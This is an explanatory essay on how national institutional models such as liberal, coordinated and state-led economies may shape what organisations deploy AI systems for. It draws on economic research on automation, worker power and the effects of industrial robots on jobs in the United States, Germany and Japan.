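# How national institutional models shape the goals that AI systems are deployed to pursue

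## What is a national institutional model, and what is a deployment objective?

Countries with access to the same technology can run their economies very differently. In the United States, dispersed shareholders own most large companies, and managers can lay off staff with few restrictions. In Germany, employees elect some members of large companies' supervisory boards, and unions and employers' associations negotiate wages for whole industries. In China, the government directs much investment, and the ruling party expects private firms to follow its policies. A country's *national institutional model* is its typical combination of corporate governance (who controls companies and for whom), labour relations, finance and state organisation. Scholars of comparative political economy have used such models to explain why rich countries differ in how they train workers, restrain wages and develop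 products. A newer question is whether these models also explain what companies and governments use artificial intelligence for.

A *deployment objective* is the purpose for which an organisation uses an AI system. A bank may use a language model to answer customers with fewer staff, to help its existing staff, or to check their typing speed. This purpose is distinct from what the developer trained the system to do. The distinction matters because organisations in many countries use the same few AI models, most of them built in the United States or China. If organisations in two countries use the same model for different purposes, at least part of the difference must be due to something other than the software.

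### Five problems and two ways of solving them

The best-known account of national differences is Hall and Soskice's *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). It starts from the firm, whereas earlier scholars had sorted countries by the strength of the state or the organisation of the unions. Hall and Soskice argue that a firm does well only if it manages its relationships, which is difficult because the people it deals with can hide information, hold back effort or leave. They single out five problems. The firm has to raise money from investors who cannot see how it is run, and to bargain over wages and conditions. It needs workers with the right skills, while workers have to guess which skills will pay. It has to deal with suppliers and research partners who might exploit what they learn. And it has to get its own employees to cooperate and share what they know.

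In a *liberal market economy*, firms solve these problems mainly through markets, formal contracts and the authority of managers. The United States is the main example. Investors there judge a company by its published accounts and share price, and a company whose price falls risks a hostile takeover, so managers watch current profit. Managers can hire and fire freely, and no law requires them to set up a body that represents the staff. Workers who expect to change jobs learn general skills that any employer will pay for. Companies hesitate to fund long apprenticeships because a rival could poach the trainees. New technology spreads when engineers change employers or one firm sells another a licence.

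In a *coordinated market economy* (Germany is the standard example), firms rely on associations, bargaining and long-term relations. Investors learn how a company is doing through cross-shareholdings, suppliers and industry associations, so they can offer *patient capital*, which is finance that does not depend on quick returns or current profit. Managers need the agreement of a supervisory board that includes employee representatives. Industry-wide wage agreements equalise pay for the same skill, which makes poaching harder and apprenticeships worth their cost. Employees elect a *works council* with legal rights over matters such as monitoring, working hours and dismissals, and the resulting job security gives them a reason to learn skills useful only to their present employer.

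Hall and Soskice illustrate their theory with evidence from the economist Michael Knetter, who compared how British and German exporters responded when a rise in the exchange rate made their goods more expensive abroad. British firms tended to pass the increase on to customers and protect their profits, while German firms held their prices and accepted lower profits to keep their market share. Hall and Soskice attribute the British response to investors who punish low profits and labour markets that let firms shed workers when sales fall. In their account, German firms had more patient investors and found layoffs harder. A similar argument about AI would need a shock common to both countries, two different responses, and an identifiable institution behind each step of the explanation.

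Hall and Soskice classify six large members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, as liberal: the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland. They classify ten as coordinated, including Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries. Another six, including France, Italy and Spain, fit neither group well. Coordinated economies also differ from one another. German firms cooperate within an industry, whereas Japanese firms compete hard within an industry and cooperate within groups of companies that span several industries. The two types are ends of a spectrum, and neither guarantees economic success. The coordinated economies grew faster on average from 1961 to 1973, and the liberal ones grew faster from 1985 to 1998.

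### Why the parts hold together

Without the idea of *institutional complementarity*, the typology would do little more than classify countries. Two institutions are complementary when one works better because the other is present. Patient capital and long-term employment are the usual example. A firm whose investors will tolerate a bad year can credibly promise its workers that they will keep their jobs through it. A firm under threat of takeover cannot make that promise credibly, and does better where the law lets it cut staff quickly. If this is right, countries should tend to have market arrangements in both finance and labour or in neither, and countries with a mixture should perform worse.

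Hall and Gingerich (2009) tested both claims on twenty OECD countries in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*. They estimated how much each country relies on markets versus strategic coordination, using six indicators that include the size of the stock market, the level at which unions and employers coordinate wages, and the share of workers who have been in their job for less than a year. Their scale runs from 0 for the most market-based country in the sample to 1 for the most coordinated.

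| Country | Labour relations | Corporate governance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Australia | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Switzerland | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Sweden | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| France | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Japan | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Germany | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Coordination in labour relations and coordination in corporate governance go together, with an estimated correlation of 0.81. Where labour relations are at the market end of the scale, moving corporate governance from the market end to the coordinated end lowers predicted annual growth per head from 2.99 to 0.61 per cent. Where labour relations are at the coordinated end, the same move raises it from 1.21 to 2.83 per cent. This growth result is less secure than the correlation, because Hall and Gingerich had only one fixed score per country, mostly from the early 1990s, to explain growth from 1971 to 1997. They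 therefore could not control for every other lasting trait of a country, and something else about these countries may explain part of the result. They also decline to say what produced the correlation.

Critics took the theory to mean that institutions last because they are efficient, and they objected. *Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism* argues that institutions are social and political compromises struck under particular historical conditions, and that scholars should not treat them as inputs to production. Hall and Thelen (2008), in *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism*, concede much of this. German employers loudly opposed the laws of the 1950s that strengthened labour's rights on the shop floor. Once the laws were in force, large manufacturers built a business of high-priced, high-quality goods around them, and most came to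 support their works councils. In their account, institutions survive because powerful groups have arranged their affairs around them, and because nobody can be sure that an untried alternative would work or that others would go along with it.

### Change, variety and the missing state

The same argument is a partial answer to the complaint that the theory is static. Hall and Thelen describe how institutions can change while their formal rules stay the same. From the 1970s, a growing number of small German metalworking firms left their employers' associations, and the reach of collective bargaining shrank although the bargaining system formally remained in place. Elsewhere, employers and works councils reinterpreted old rules to cover new agreements on working hours. A classification based only on statutes will miss both changes.

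It is harder to settle how far the two types have converged. Hall and Soskice expected global competition to push liberal economies towards deregulation and to change coordinated ones much less, and they cited union membership as evidence. Between the periods 1950–73 and 1985–92, the average share of workers in unions fell from 39 to 34 per cent in the liberal group and rose from 49 to 57 per cent in the coordinated one. However, much of the coordinated group's rise came from the Nordic countries; the share fell in Japan and the Netherlands and barely changed in Germany. In *Growth Regimes*, Hall (2022) gives more weight to changes that the rich democracies share. American corporations began to focus on raising their share value in the 1980s, and many European firms followed in the 1990s. By 2015 the share price determined three-quarters of chief executives' pay at large American companies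 and about half in Europe. A gap remains, but anyone who attributes a German company's AI purchases to its patient investors first has to show that those investors are still willing to wait for returns.

Firms within one country also differ. Hall and Soskice acknowledge that resources, markets and managers' abilities vary, and they claim only that national institutions make some strategies easier to pursue than others. Their account of the United States includes an exception that matters for AI, because venture-capital firms follow young technology companies closely and will fund them through years without profit. The theory is about averages, so a single company's behavior does not refute it and does little to support it.

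The strongest objection is that two types are too few. Schneider (2007) proposed four. The original two coordinate through markets and negotiation, and he added network economies, which coordinate through trust, and hierarchical economies, which coordinate through command. Friel (2024), in *The Future of Work in Diverse Economic Systems*, wants to keep the five problems and derive new types from them for emerging markets. He compares the United States, Germany and Brazil by how far their institutions standardise the tasks that make up a job. Each added type improves the fit but makes the scheme harder to disprove, and a scheme with a new type for every country that fits poorly would predict nothing.

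China nonetheless needs a separate category, because the original two give little attention to the state. Political scientist Andreas Nölke describes one in *When does state-permeated capitalism work?* (Developing Economics, 2020). In "state-permeated" capitalism, which China and India come closest to, companies get stable control and investment finance through close, often informal cooperation with public authorities. Much of this cooperation is local, and rival coalitions of regional governments and firms keep one another in check. Nölke thinks this is why the model has worked in very large countries, where no single group can capture the state. In *Party-state capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that the Communist Party has in recent years put its political survival ahead of development, and that it uses its power to discipline private capital as well as to own and subsidise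 firms.

Both accounts describe a *state-led economy*, in which the government directs much of the investment and sets firms' priorities, but they point to different uses of AI. A state focused on growth would want AI in factories, while a party focused on staying in power would also want it in censorship and policing. If local coalitions matter as much as Nölke thinks, it may be a mistake to treat China as having a single set of goals, since a port city and an inland province can want different things.

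### Four things people call the goal of an AI system

Vague terms about the technology do as much damage as a crude typology. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the political science literature, finds that scholars have been imprecise about how AI resembles or differs from other technologies. Writers use the word "goal", for example, to mean at least four things.

The *training objective* is the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve. For a language model, this is at first the probability it assigns to the actual next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. In later stages, it is usually a score for answers that human raters prefer or that an automatic check finds correct. A central question of alignment research, about the model rather than its buyer, is whether the finished model acquires aims of its own through training.

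The *behaviour the developer specifies* is a set of rules for how the model should act, such as following the customer's instructions within limits, refusing to help build weapons and not deceiving the user. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents of these rules and train their models to follow them. The *deploying organisation's purpose* is the deployment objective itself. The *government's stated aim* is what ministers write into strategies and budgets, such as higher productivity, care for an ageing population or independence from foreign suppliers. This aim may or may not reach the people who deploy a particular system.

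Suppose three organisations license the same customer-service model, with the same parameters and developer's rules. One is a publicly listed American retailer whose finance chief has told analysts that service costs will fall. The model handles refunds and late parcels, customers reach a person only after two failed attempts, and managers track the share of enquiries that never reach a member of staff. The retailer does not renew its contract with an outside call centre when it expires.

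The second is a German insurer. Management needs the works council's consent to introduce a system that could monitor employees, and the two sides agree that nobody will use its records to appraise individuals. The system finds the relevant clause in a policy and drafts a reply, which a claims handler corrects and signs. Managers track errors and how long claims take to settle.

The third is a Chinese city government, which connects the model to its public hotline. The model sorts complaints about unpaid wages, cold radiators and building noise, and forwards each one to the department responsible. Each department's superiors count how many complaints it resolves by the deadline. The same records show where residents are growing angry, so an office concerned with public order may want them too. The system then serves two purposes, and the people responsible for the first may know little about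 the second.

The three organisations could use the model without retraining it and give it almost identical instructions, such as to answer politely and keep to the documents supplied. Their deployments differ in which databases the model can reach, who receives its output, what managers measure and what happens to the people who did the work before.

This invented example shows only that the same AI model can be used for different purposes, not that institutions push firms toward these particular purposes. The insurer might leave every vacancy unfilled until it has shed as many jobs as the retailer. If orders are booming, the retailer might keep all its staff and serve more customers. Purpose is also not fully independent of the AI model, because a developer's rules can forbid some uses outright, developers design products for the buyers they expect, and a government can regulate the developer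 as well as the user.

### How to find out what a system is for

An organisation's board, software team and works council may each describe the same project differently, so researchers have to infer the project's purpose from the evidence the organisation leaves behind.

Organisations' own statements, such as national strategies, annual reports and managers' answers to surveys, are the easiest evidence to collect and also the easiest to slant. A listed company has reason to promise investors savings and to tell its staff that no one will lose a job. Comparisons between countries face a worse problem, because institutions may affect how organisations describe AI without affecting how they use it. Two managers may use the same software for the same work, but a German one who has to win over a works council will talk about relieving employees, while an American one with a quarterly earnings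 call will talk about efficiency.

Purchases are more credible because they cost money. A public tender for cameras that can match faces against a watch list reveals a good deal about what the police intend, but a subscription to a general-purpose assistant reveals almost nothing, since the buyer can use it for any task. Private contracts are also mostly confidential, military ones even more so, and organisations buy a lot of software that nobody ends up using.

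Logs give more direct evidence of practice because they record what people ask a system to do and whether they hand over a whole task or work through it with the system. Researchers often interpret handing over a task as *automation*, which means using a technology to do a worker's tasks, and working through it together as *augmentation*, which means using the technology to make the worker more capable. This inference is unreliable because logs record tasks, not jobs. An analyst who delegates an entire report may be about to lose their job, or may now produce three reports a week and be more valuable to their employer. Access is also limited, since AI model providers hold most of the logs and each sees only its own customers.

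The last kind of evidence is what the organisation does with the gains. It can use the time or money saved to cut its payroll, lower prices, raise wages, pay dividends, shorten hours or provide more service. The retailer and the insurer would differ here even if their transcripts looked alike. This evidence is the most informative, but it takes the longest to arrive. It also needs a comparison with what would have happened anyway, since firms cut staff in recessions with or without new software, and a company that hoped to grow may not find enough demand.

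When these kinds of evidence conflict, what an organisation did with its money and staff should count for more than what it announced. Comparisons between countries need the same kind of evidence from each, because comparing American layoffs with German strategy papers would appear to show a national difference even if every firm in both countries used AI in the same way.

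## What would the theory predict, and what would count against it?

A theory of national institutions can explain how countries use AI only if some pattern of use would prove it wrong. "Germany will use AI differently from the United States" is too weak a prediction, because any two countries differ in something. For each institution, the theory needs a prediction about a particular kind of use and an observation that would refute it. Automation is the easiest use to start with, because a firm deciding whether to automate a job can compare sums of money.

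### A rule for automating a job

Suppose a firm could hand a job over to an AI system. Let *s* be what it would save in wages and other labour costs, and *c* the cost of buying, installing and supervising the system. Let *D* be the displacement cost, which includes the earnings the worker loses while looking for work, the cost of retraining and any drop in pay in the next job. The firm rarely pays all of *D*. Laws and agreements make it pay a share θ, between 0 and 1, through severance pay, notice periods or a duty to find the worker another post. A firm that cares only about profit automates the job if

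*s* > *c* + θ*D*.

Suppose, with invented figures in euros per year, that the saving *s* is 12,000, the cost *c* is 9,000 and the displacement cost *D* is 10,000. At θ = 0 the firm gains 3,000 by automating, so it does. At θ = 0.5 the saving would have to exceed 14,000, so the firm keeps the worker. The decision changes at θ = 0.3, where the firm's share of the displacement cost equals the 3,000 gain. If a second job has the same costs but a saving of 20,000, the firm automates it even if it bears the entire displacement cost. Worker power should therefore prevent low-gain automation but not high-gain automation.

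The first job resembles what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call *so-so automation*, which displaces workers while raising productivity only a little. In an interview for Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019), Acemoglu contrasted recent automation with the assembly line, which also created work for machinists, engineers and financiers. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower American employment growth to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. A high θ would block the kind of automation that raises productivity least.

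The rule also implies that the effect of worker power may be temporary. If the cost of the system falls from 9,000 to 5,000, the firm with θ = 0.5 automates the first job too. A survey could then find a large difference between two countries that disappears within a few years. The prediction fails if low-gain automation arrives at the same time regardless of what firms must pay to displace people. It also fails if a moderate θ blocks high-gain and low-gain automation equally, which would suggest that something other than displacement costs is holding firms back.

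### When worker power encourages automation

So far the saving *s* has not depended on worker power, but unions can also raise wages. If bargaining raises pay for the first job by 4,000 euros, the saving rises to 16,000 euros and the firm automates even at θ = 0.5.

Economists call pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere a *rent*. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model firms that compare the cost of a machine with the wage they pay, including rent, and so target high-rent jobs. This can make a country poorer. If 4,000 of the original 12,000 saving is rent, automation costs 9,000 but frees labour worth only 8,000 elsewhere. The firm gains 3,000 while the economy loses 1,000, excluding the displacement cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3 per cent between 1980 and 2016, but that the targeting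 of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the gain. The estimate depends on a model in which rents do not adjust to automation.

Power over dismissals and power over pay therefore have opposite effects. Research on industrial robots suggests that both matter. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) covers 19 countries from 2006 to 2016 and finds fewer robots where the law made dismissal harder. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) covers 53 countries from 1993 to 2013 and finds more robots where institutions such as strong unions favoured labour. These findings need not conflict, because they concern different institutions.

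They also agree that the incentive to automate is greatest in industries that rely on expensive specialised equipment. A firm that has already paid for such equipment loses money if its workers strike, so they can demand higher wages. In Presidente's model, workers receive a share of the revenue left after subtracting only the capital cost that the firm could recover if production stopped. Suppose revenue is 100, capital costs 60 and the workers' share is half. If the firm could recover all its capital, the wage is half of 40, or 20. If it could recover only half, the wage is half of 70, or 35. Economists call this problem *hold-up*, and firms can avoid it by using robots instead of workers. Presidente found a stronger link between labour-friendly institutions and robots in industries with high sunk costs, and Traverso and colleagues found that strict dismissal law went with relatively more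 robots in capital-intensive industries. An insurance office has much less sunk capital than a car plant, so hold-up should give it less reason to automate with AI.

Trust between managers and workers' representatives also complicates the prediction. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) note in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it. An American union and a German works council could therefore have opposite effects even if they were equally strong. Comparing similar workplaces with and without works councils tests the rule more directly than comparing national union membership does.

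### Five kinds of technology

The rule covers only the replacement of an existing job. A firm that decides against replacing its claims handlers may leave their work unchanged, so less automation does not imply more augmentation. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technological change by their effects on the value of human expertise and on labour's share of income.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income |
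|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | May rise or fall |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics | Rises | Rises |

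A better tool can lower an electrician's pay if the price of the work falls faster than the amount of work grows. An oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that once required a blood sample and a laboratory, which is good for the technician but may not be for the laboratory staff. Only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously "pro-worker" in this scheme. For example, Ethernet and fibre-optic networks made cabling more complex, and electricians who learned to install them could charge for a new skill.

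Acemoglu and colleagues expect markets to supply too few tools that create new tasks. Managers may prefer tools that make well-paid workers easier to replace, even if productivity falls somewhat, as long as profits rise. Developers then build what those managers want to buy. Leading AI companies already have the skills and customers for automation software, while tools that create new tasks may need years of investment. Many developers also regard machines that exceed all human abilities as the field's highest goal. Workers, for their part, may resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

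Nobody has measured the shortage of pro-worker tools that the argument is meant to explain. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their view of what firms are adopting as an informal assessment, and they accept that pro-worker tools might be less profitable or not yet feasible. Their case for collaboration also depends on AI being too unreliable to work alone in most expert jobs, so it weakens as systems improve. The economist Joshua Gans complained that the paper left him unsure what pro-worker AI is, and the paper's own examples give his complaint some support. Acemoglu and colleagues classify a search tool for American patent examiners as pro-worker only tentatively, because it might just speed up existing work.

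One comparison by Acemoglu and colleagues nonetheless helps separate a deployment objective from the underlying technology. An AI assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest gives advice on each task and checks the finished work. Amazon manages its Flex delivery drivers through a phone app and can also dismiss them through it. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two systems differ little technologically, but the cleaners' assistant is meant to support workers' autonomy, while the Flex app is apparently meant to control them. Nobody yet knows whether employers would find it more profitable to use the assistant to control workers instead.

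### Owners, investors and governments

Who controls a firm should affect which savings it counts as gains. A shareholder benefits as much from a euro saved by cutting above-market pay as from a euro of higher productivity, but a board member elected by the employees would see the pay cut as a loss to them. Firms that answer mainly to shareholders should therefore more often automate well-paid jobs for small productivity gains, and should pass more of the savings to investors. It would count against the theory if similar firms with and without employee representatives on their boards adopted the same tool, cut the same jobs and divided the gains in the same way.

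Finance should affect how long a firm can wait for a return. Suppose an automation tool saves 5,000 euros a year from the start, while a tool that helps staff take on harder work brings in nothing for two years and 9,000 euros a year after that. The first tool yields more over three years (15,000 euros against 9,000), but the second yields more over six (36,000 against 30,000), so firms with patient capital should favour the second.

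This prediction holds only if augmentation takes longer to pay off than automation. A patient investor could also fund ten years of work on a robot that replaces electricians. If firms with patient owners choose the same mix of slow and fast projects as their rivals, the theory is wrong about finance. If they choose more slow projects but those projects automate work, patient ownership affects which projects firms choose but does not favour workers.

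For governments, the theory must make separate predictions about aims and abilities. In a state-led economy, firms should put AI to the uses that officials favour even when other uses would earn more, and purchases and deployments should change when official priorities do. If they do not, or if the same uses spread just as fast where no government asked for them, state direction does not explain how AI is used. If a government has big plans but little *state capacity*, the practical ability to raise money, administer and enforce decisions, its strategies should change few deployments.

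A country's type is a poor guide to its government's influence in a particular sector. Even in the United States, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, government insurance programmes pay 43 per cent of health spending. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties for hospitals, the share with electronic health records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. A similar programme for AI in American hospitals would be evidence of the power of public money and count against a theory that expects markets to decide everything in a liberal economy.

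### Other explanations for the same differences

Germany and the United States differ in more than their institutions, and several of the other differences predict similar patterns of automation.

*Industry mix* is the most obvious alternative explanation. Presidente reports that motor vehicle manufacturing alone accounts for almost half of the industrial robots in use in the OECD, so a country that makes many cars will have many robots. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same industry had 5 robots per thousand employees in Ireland, 40 in the Netherlands and about 100 in Japan and France. For AI, the equivalent is the share of a country's work done in software, finance and other office jobs.

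Higher *wages* raise *s* directly, whatever their cause, so a country with scarce labour and weak unions can have as much reason to automate as one with abundant labour and strong unions. A study that doesn't control for wages may therefore attribute the effect of scarce labour to institutions, but controlling for wages removes any effect that institutions have through pay.

*Ageing* has the best evidence, at least for robots. In 2014 there were 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers in the United States, 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) argues that ageing countries run short of the younger and middle-aged workers who do manual production tasks, and that firms buy robots to replace them. It attributes about 35 per cent of the variation in robot adoption between countries to ageing, and calculates that the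 gap between the United States and Germany would halve if the two had the same demographic trends. Germany and Japan are also leading coordinated economies, so a researcher who simply compared countries could easily mistake the effect of ageing for the effect of institutions. The result may not apply to AI, because the paper found no such effect of ageing on computers, and language models mostly do office work.

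Management could matter more for AI than for robots, because a general-purpose assistant has no fixed place on a production line. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists managerial competence and task redesign among the reasons similar technologies have different effects in different countries. The paper offers a framework and does not estimate how much management matters.

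*Shared suppliers* would make countries more alike. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a few dominant AI companies spread their technology choices to everyone who builds on their products. If those companies mostly sell automation, German and American firms choose from the same narrow range, which leaves institutions less to influence. But countries can still use the same product differently. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which tracks use of the company's Claude models, found that people in countries with low adoption were more likely to delegate whole tasks, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. People in high-adoption countries more often learned from the model or worked through a task with it.

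Experience could also explain that pattern, since low-adoption countries may have a larger share of beginners. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's data that experienced users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than new ones to simply hand Claude an instruction. If experience explains the national difference, that difference should fade as users in late-adopting countries gain practice, whereas an effect of labour law should persist.

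### Why the test is hard, and which studies to trust

There are too few countries to separate all these explanations. Hall and Gingerich had only twenty, and they found a correlation of 0.81 between labour relations and corporate governance. The two measures therefore share about two-thirds of their variation, which makes an estimate of the separate effect of either about 1.7 times as uncertain as it would be if they were unrelated. Institutional complementarity makes this problem unavoidable, because the more closely institutions fit together, the fewer countries have one without the other.

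Causation can also run the other way. Traverso and colleagues describe how robots can weaken unions by widening the productivity gap between skilled and unskilled workers, who then find it harder to act together. A country's unions might therefore be strong because it has few robots.

The European Union's AI Act makes regulation harder to compare across countries because it applies in all 27 member states, which together provide closer to one observation of a law than 27. The shared law helps studies of how firms use AI. If firms in liberal Ireland and coordinated Germany use AI differently, the text of the Act cannot be the reason, although national authorities may enforce it differently.

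A correlation across countries is the weakest evidence, because any of the rival explanations might produce it. Comparing workers in the same occupation, industry and size of firm is better, because it removes the *composition effect*, the part of a national difference that comes from different mixes of workers and firms. But such adjustments can remove too much. If German institutions are one reason Germany makes so many cars, holding industry constant hides part of their effect.

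Presidente's design is stronger because he compared industries within countries. He asked whether the association between labour-friendly institutions and greater robot use was stronger in industries with high sunk costs. A trait that affects all of a country's industries equally, such as its general attitude to technology, could not produce that pattern, but one that matters more in some industries could. Presidente also cautions that his results are not necessarily causal.

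A stronger test uses a source of variation that the technology could not have caused. Acemoglu and Restrepo used past birth rates to predict ageing, since robots cannot have changed how many children people had decades earlier. They also compared local labour markets within the United States, where national institutions are the same. Researchers studying unions or company boards have no equally convenient source of variation.

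The best test is a reform that changes the law for some firms but not for similar ones, so that researchers can compare the two groups before and after. Traverso and colleagues cite work by David Autor and others that used changes in American states' dismissal laws. Autor and his colleagues found signs that productivity fell where protection increased, and that stronger protection was associated with more capital per worker. For AI, the ideal test would be a change in consultation rights that applied only above a certain number of employees, shortly before firms above and below that number adopted the same system.

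Even a reform whose effect can be isolated tests only part of the theory, because it shows what one law does while the country's other institutions stay the same. If institutions are complementary, that effect depends on the others. Giving American workers seats on company boards might not change how their employers use AI, and a defender of the theory could reply that board seats need patient investors and industry-wide bargaining to work. That reply is legitimate only if the defender named those conditions before seeing the result. A fair test would compare similar reforms in two countries, one with the supporting institutions and one without, and the theory would fail the test if the effects were the same.

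## Did national institutions shape how earlier production technologies were used?

Matched reforms of that kind are rare, but countries with very different institutions have been adopting the same machines for decades. Researchers have compared what inventors in these countries patented, what happened to workers when robots were introduced, how much firms gained from computers, and who programmed automatic machine tools. Only some of this evidence supports an institutional explanation, and the oldest and best-known prediction has held up poorly.

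### Radical and incremental invention

Hall and Soskice predicted that liberal market economies would specialise in *radical innovation*, meaning entirely new products or major changes in how firms make things. They expected coordinated market economies to specialise in *incremental innovation*, the steady improvement of existing products. A biotechnology start-up needs investors willing to risk their money and scientists it can hire quickly and dismiss if the project fails. A maker of printing presses depends more on skilled workers who know the product well and feel secure enough to suggest changes to their own jobs.

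To test this, Hall and Soskice compared American and German patents in 30 fields of technology, in 1983–84 and again in 1993–94. The two countries' specializations were nearly opposite. Germans patented heavily in mechanical engineering, transport and machine tools, and Americans in biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications. But two countries are too few to establish a rule about two types of economy. Hall and Soskice also classified whole fields as radical or incremental, although a biotechnology patent can be trivial and a machine-tool patent can transform an industry.

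Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, compared many more countries. He counted patents and scientific articles, and also weighted them by how often later work cited them, since important work tends to be cited more. The data did not support the prediction, and the evidence in its favour depended heavily on the United States. Without it, innovation in the liberal economies was not noticeably more radical than in the coordinated ones. This damages the theory because it predicts the same pattern in other liberal economies, such as Britain, Canada and Australia. The United States also has a huge home market, large military research budgets and universities that attract scientists from around the world, any of which could explain its record.

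Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2007) also used patent citations, and at first rejected the hypothesis for manufacturing as a whole. Their published article, *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?* (2009), still rejected it as a general rule but found that it held in a substantial number of industries on one measure, the range of fields in which later inventors cited a patent. Some version of the hypothesis may therefore be true of particular industries. However, patents record what people invent, and most firms that use robots did not help invent them.

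### Robots and jobs in three countries

Statistics on industrial robots usually give totals for each industry in a country, not for each town. Economists therefore use a local area's initial mix of industries to estimate how many robots it gained. For example, German car makers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014. If a tenth of a district's workers built cars in 1994, economists estimate that it gained more than 10 robots per thousand workers from car making. They then check whether employment grew more slowly in places with higher estimates. To exclude purely domestic causes, such as a local boom that leads firms to both buy robots and hire people, they use only the part of each estimate that robot adoption in other rich countries can predict.

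With this method, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found that one more robot per thousand workers in an American local labour market between 1990 and 2007 lowered the share of the local population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent. Other areas gained from cheaper goods, so the estimated national losses are smaller, at 0.2 percentage points for employment (about 3.3 jobs per robot) and 0.42 per cent for wages. Employment and wages in the exposed areas had not followed a different trend between 1970 and 1990, and the result does not depend on the car industry. They found no such losses from computers or other machinery.

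Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, repeated the analysis for 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. Each robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer jobs in manufacturing and about 2 more jobs elsewhere, so total employment hardly changed. Both estimates are imprecise, and neither is clearly different from zero under the more cautious of the paper's two sets of standard errors.

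*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) studies Japan using data on robot prices going back to 1978. Welding robots became much cheaper and assembly robots less so, which helped industries that do a lot of welding. A 1 per cent fall in the price of an industry's robots raised its use of robots by 1.54 per cent and its employment by 0.44 per cent. Adachi and colleagues explain the extra jobs by lower costs, which let the industries sell more, mainly to Japanese customers. At the local level, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 1.9 per cent, whereas the comparable American estimate is a fall of 1.7 per cent.

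| Country | Period | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers on the local share of people in work | Manufacturing employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1990–2007 | −0.39 points | Fell |
| Germany | 1994–2014 | +0.01 points (not distinguishable from zero) | Fell |
| Japan | 1978–2017 | +0.12 points (not distinguishable from zero) | Rose |

The Japanese result looks smaller in this table because people moved to the areas with more robots, so population grew almost as fast as employment. Hours per worker also fell by 1.9 per cent, so total hours hardly changed. More people shared the work, and their hourly pay rose by 4 per cent.

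Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) applied the American method to Japan and found no clear link between robots and total employment, but a positive one in manufacturing, so the contrast with the United States does not seem to come from different methods. The difference in period may matter more. According to a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Japan's experience is peculiar because its firms adopted robots so early and bought them from domestic makers. Jobs building robots do not explain the gains, however, since Adachi and colleagues got similar results when they excluded those workers.

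### How much of the difference is institutional?

The best evidence for an institutional effect is how the harm was distributed among workers in Germany. Factory workers in the more exposed districts were more likely than other factory workers to still be at their original plant twenty years later. About three-quarters of this extra employment was in a new occupation, which tended to pay more and involve less routine work. The main losers were young people, who found fewer openings in factories and started their careers in services instead. Workers who had to leave their original employer also lost earnings.

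Dauth and colleagues suggest that layoffs were expensive, while rising productivity gave the same firms other jobs to fill. German firms faced higher displacement costs than American ones and still installed more robots, which complicates the prediction that such costs discourage automation. If a growing firm needs technicians anyway, it can move a welder to a new post at little cost, so worker power may change what happens to the welder without preventing the firm from installing the robot. A firm with shrinking sales would not have such a post to offer.

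Dauth and colleagues tested whether labour's strength mattered by dividing the districts by union membership in 1993. Where membership was above the median, exposed workers' tendency to stay at their plant was twice as strong as in the other districts, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. The comparison has the advantage of holding national law constant. But each gap is only about as large as its standard error, if one treats the two groups of districts as independent samples, so chance could easily have produced them. Dauth and colleagues also warn that the effect may not be causal, because strongly unionised regions could differ in other ways, such as local preferences.

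Unions are an even less convincing explanation for the new service jobs that kept total German employment steady. Most of these jobs were in services that businesses buy, such as computing, cleaning and security, and they appeared mainly where car makers had installed robots. Germany exports many cars, so cheaper production could raise sales far more than it would in an industry that serves only local customers. Some of the jobs may also not have been new. If a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, the statistics show one job fewer in manufacturing and one more in services, though the same person may be doing the same work.

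Adachi and colleagues suggest that Japanese firms may have adopted robots early partly because of long-term employment, pay that rises with seniority, and unions that represent a company's employees rather than a single trade. A welder in such a union can move to another job in the firm without leaving the union, and so has less reason to oppose a welding robot. This explanation is plausible but untested, as Adachi and colleagues did not compare firms with and without these practices.

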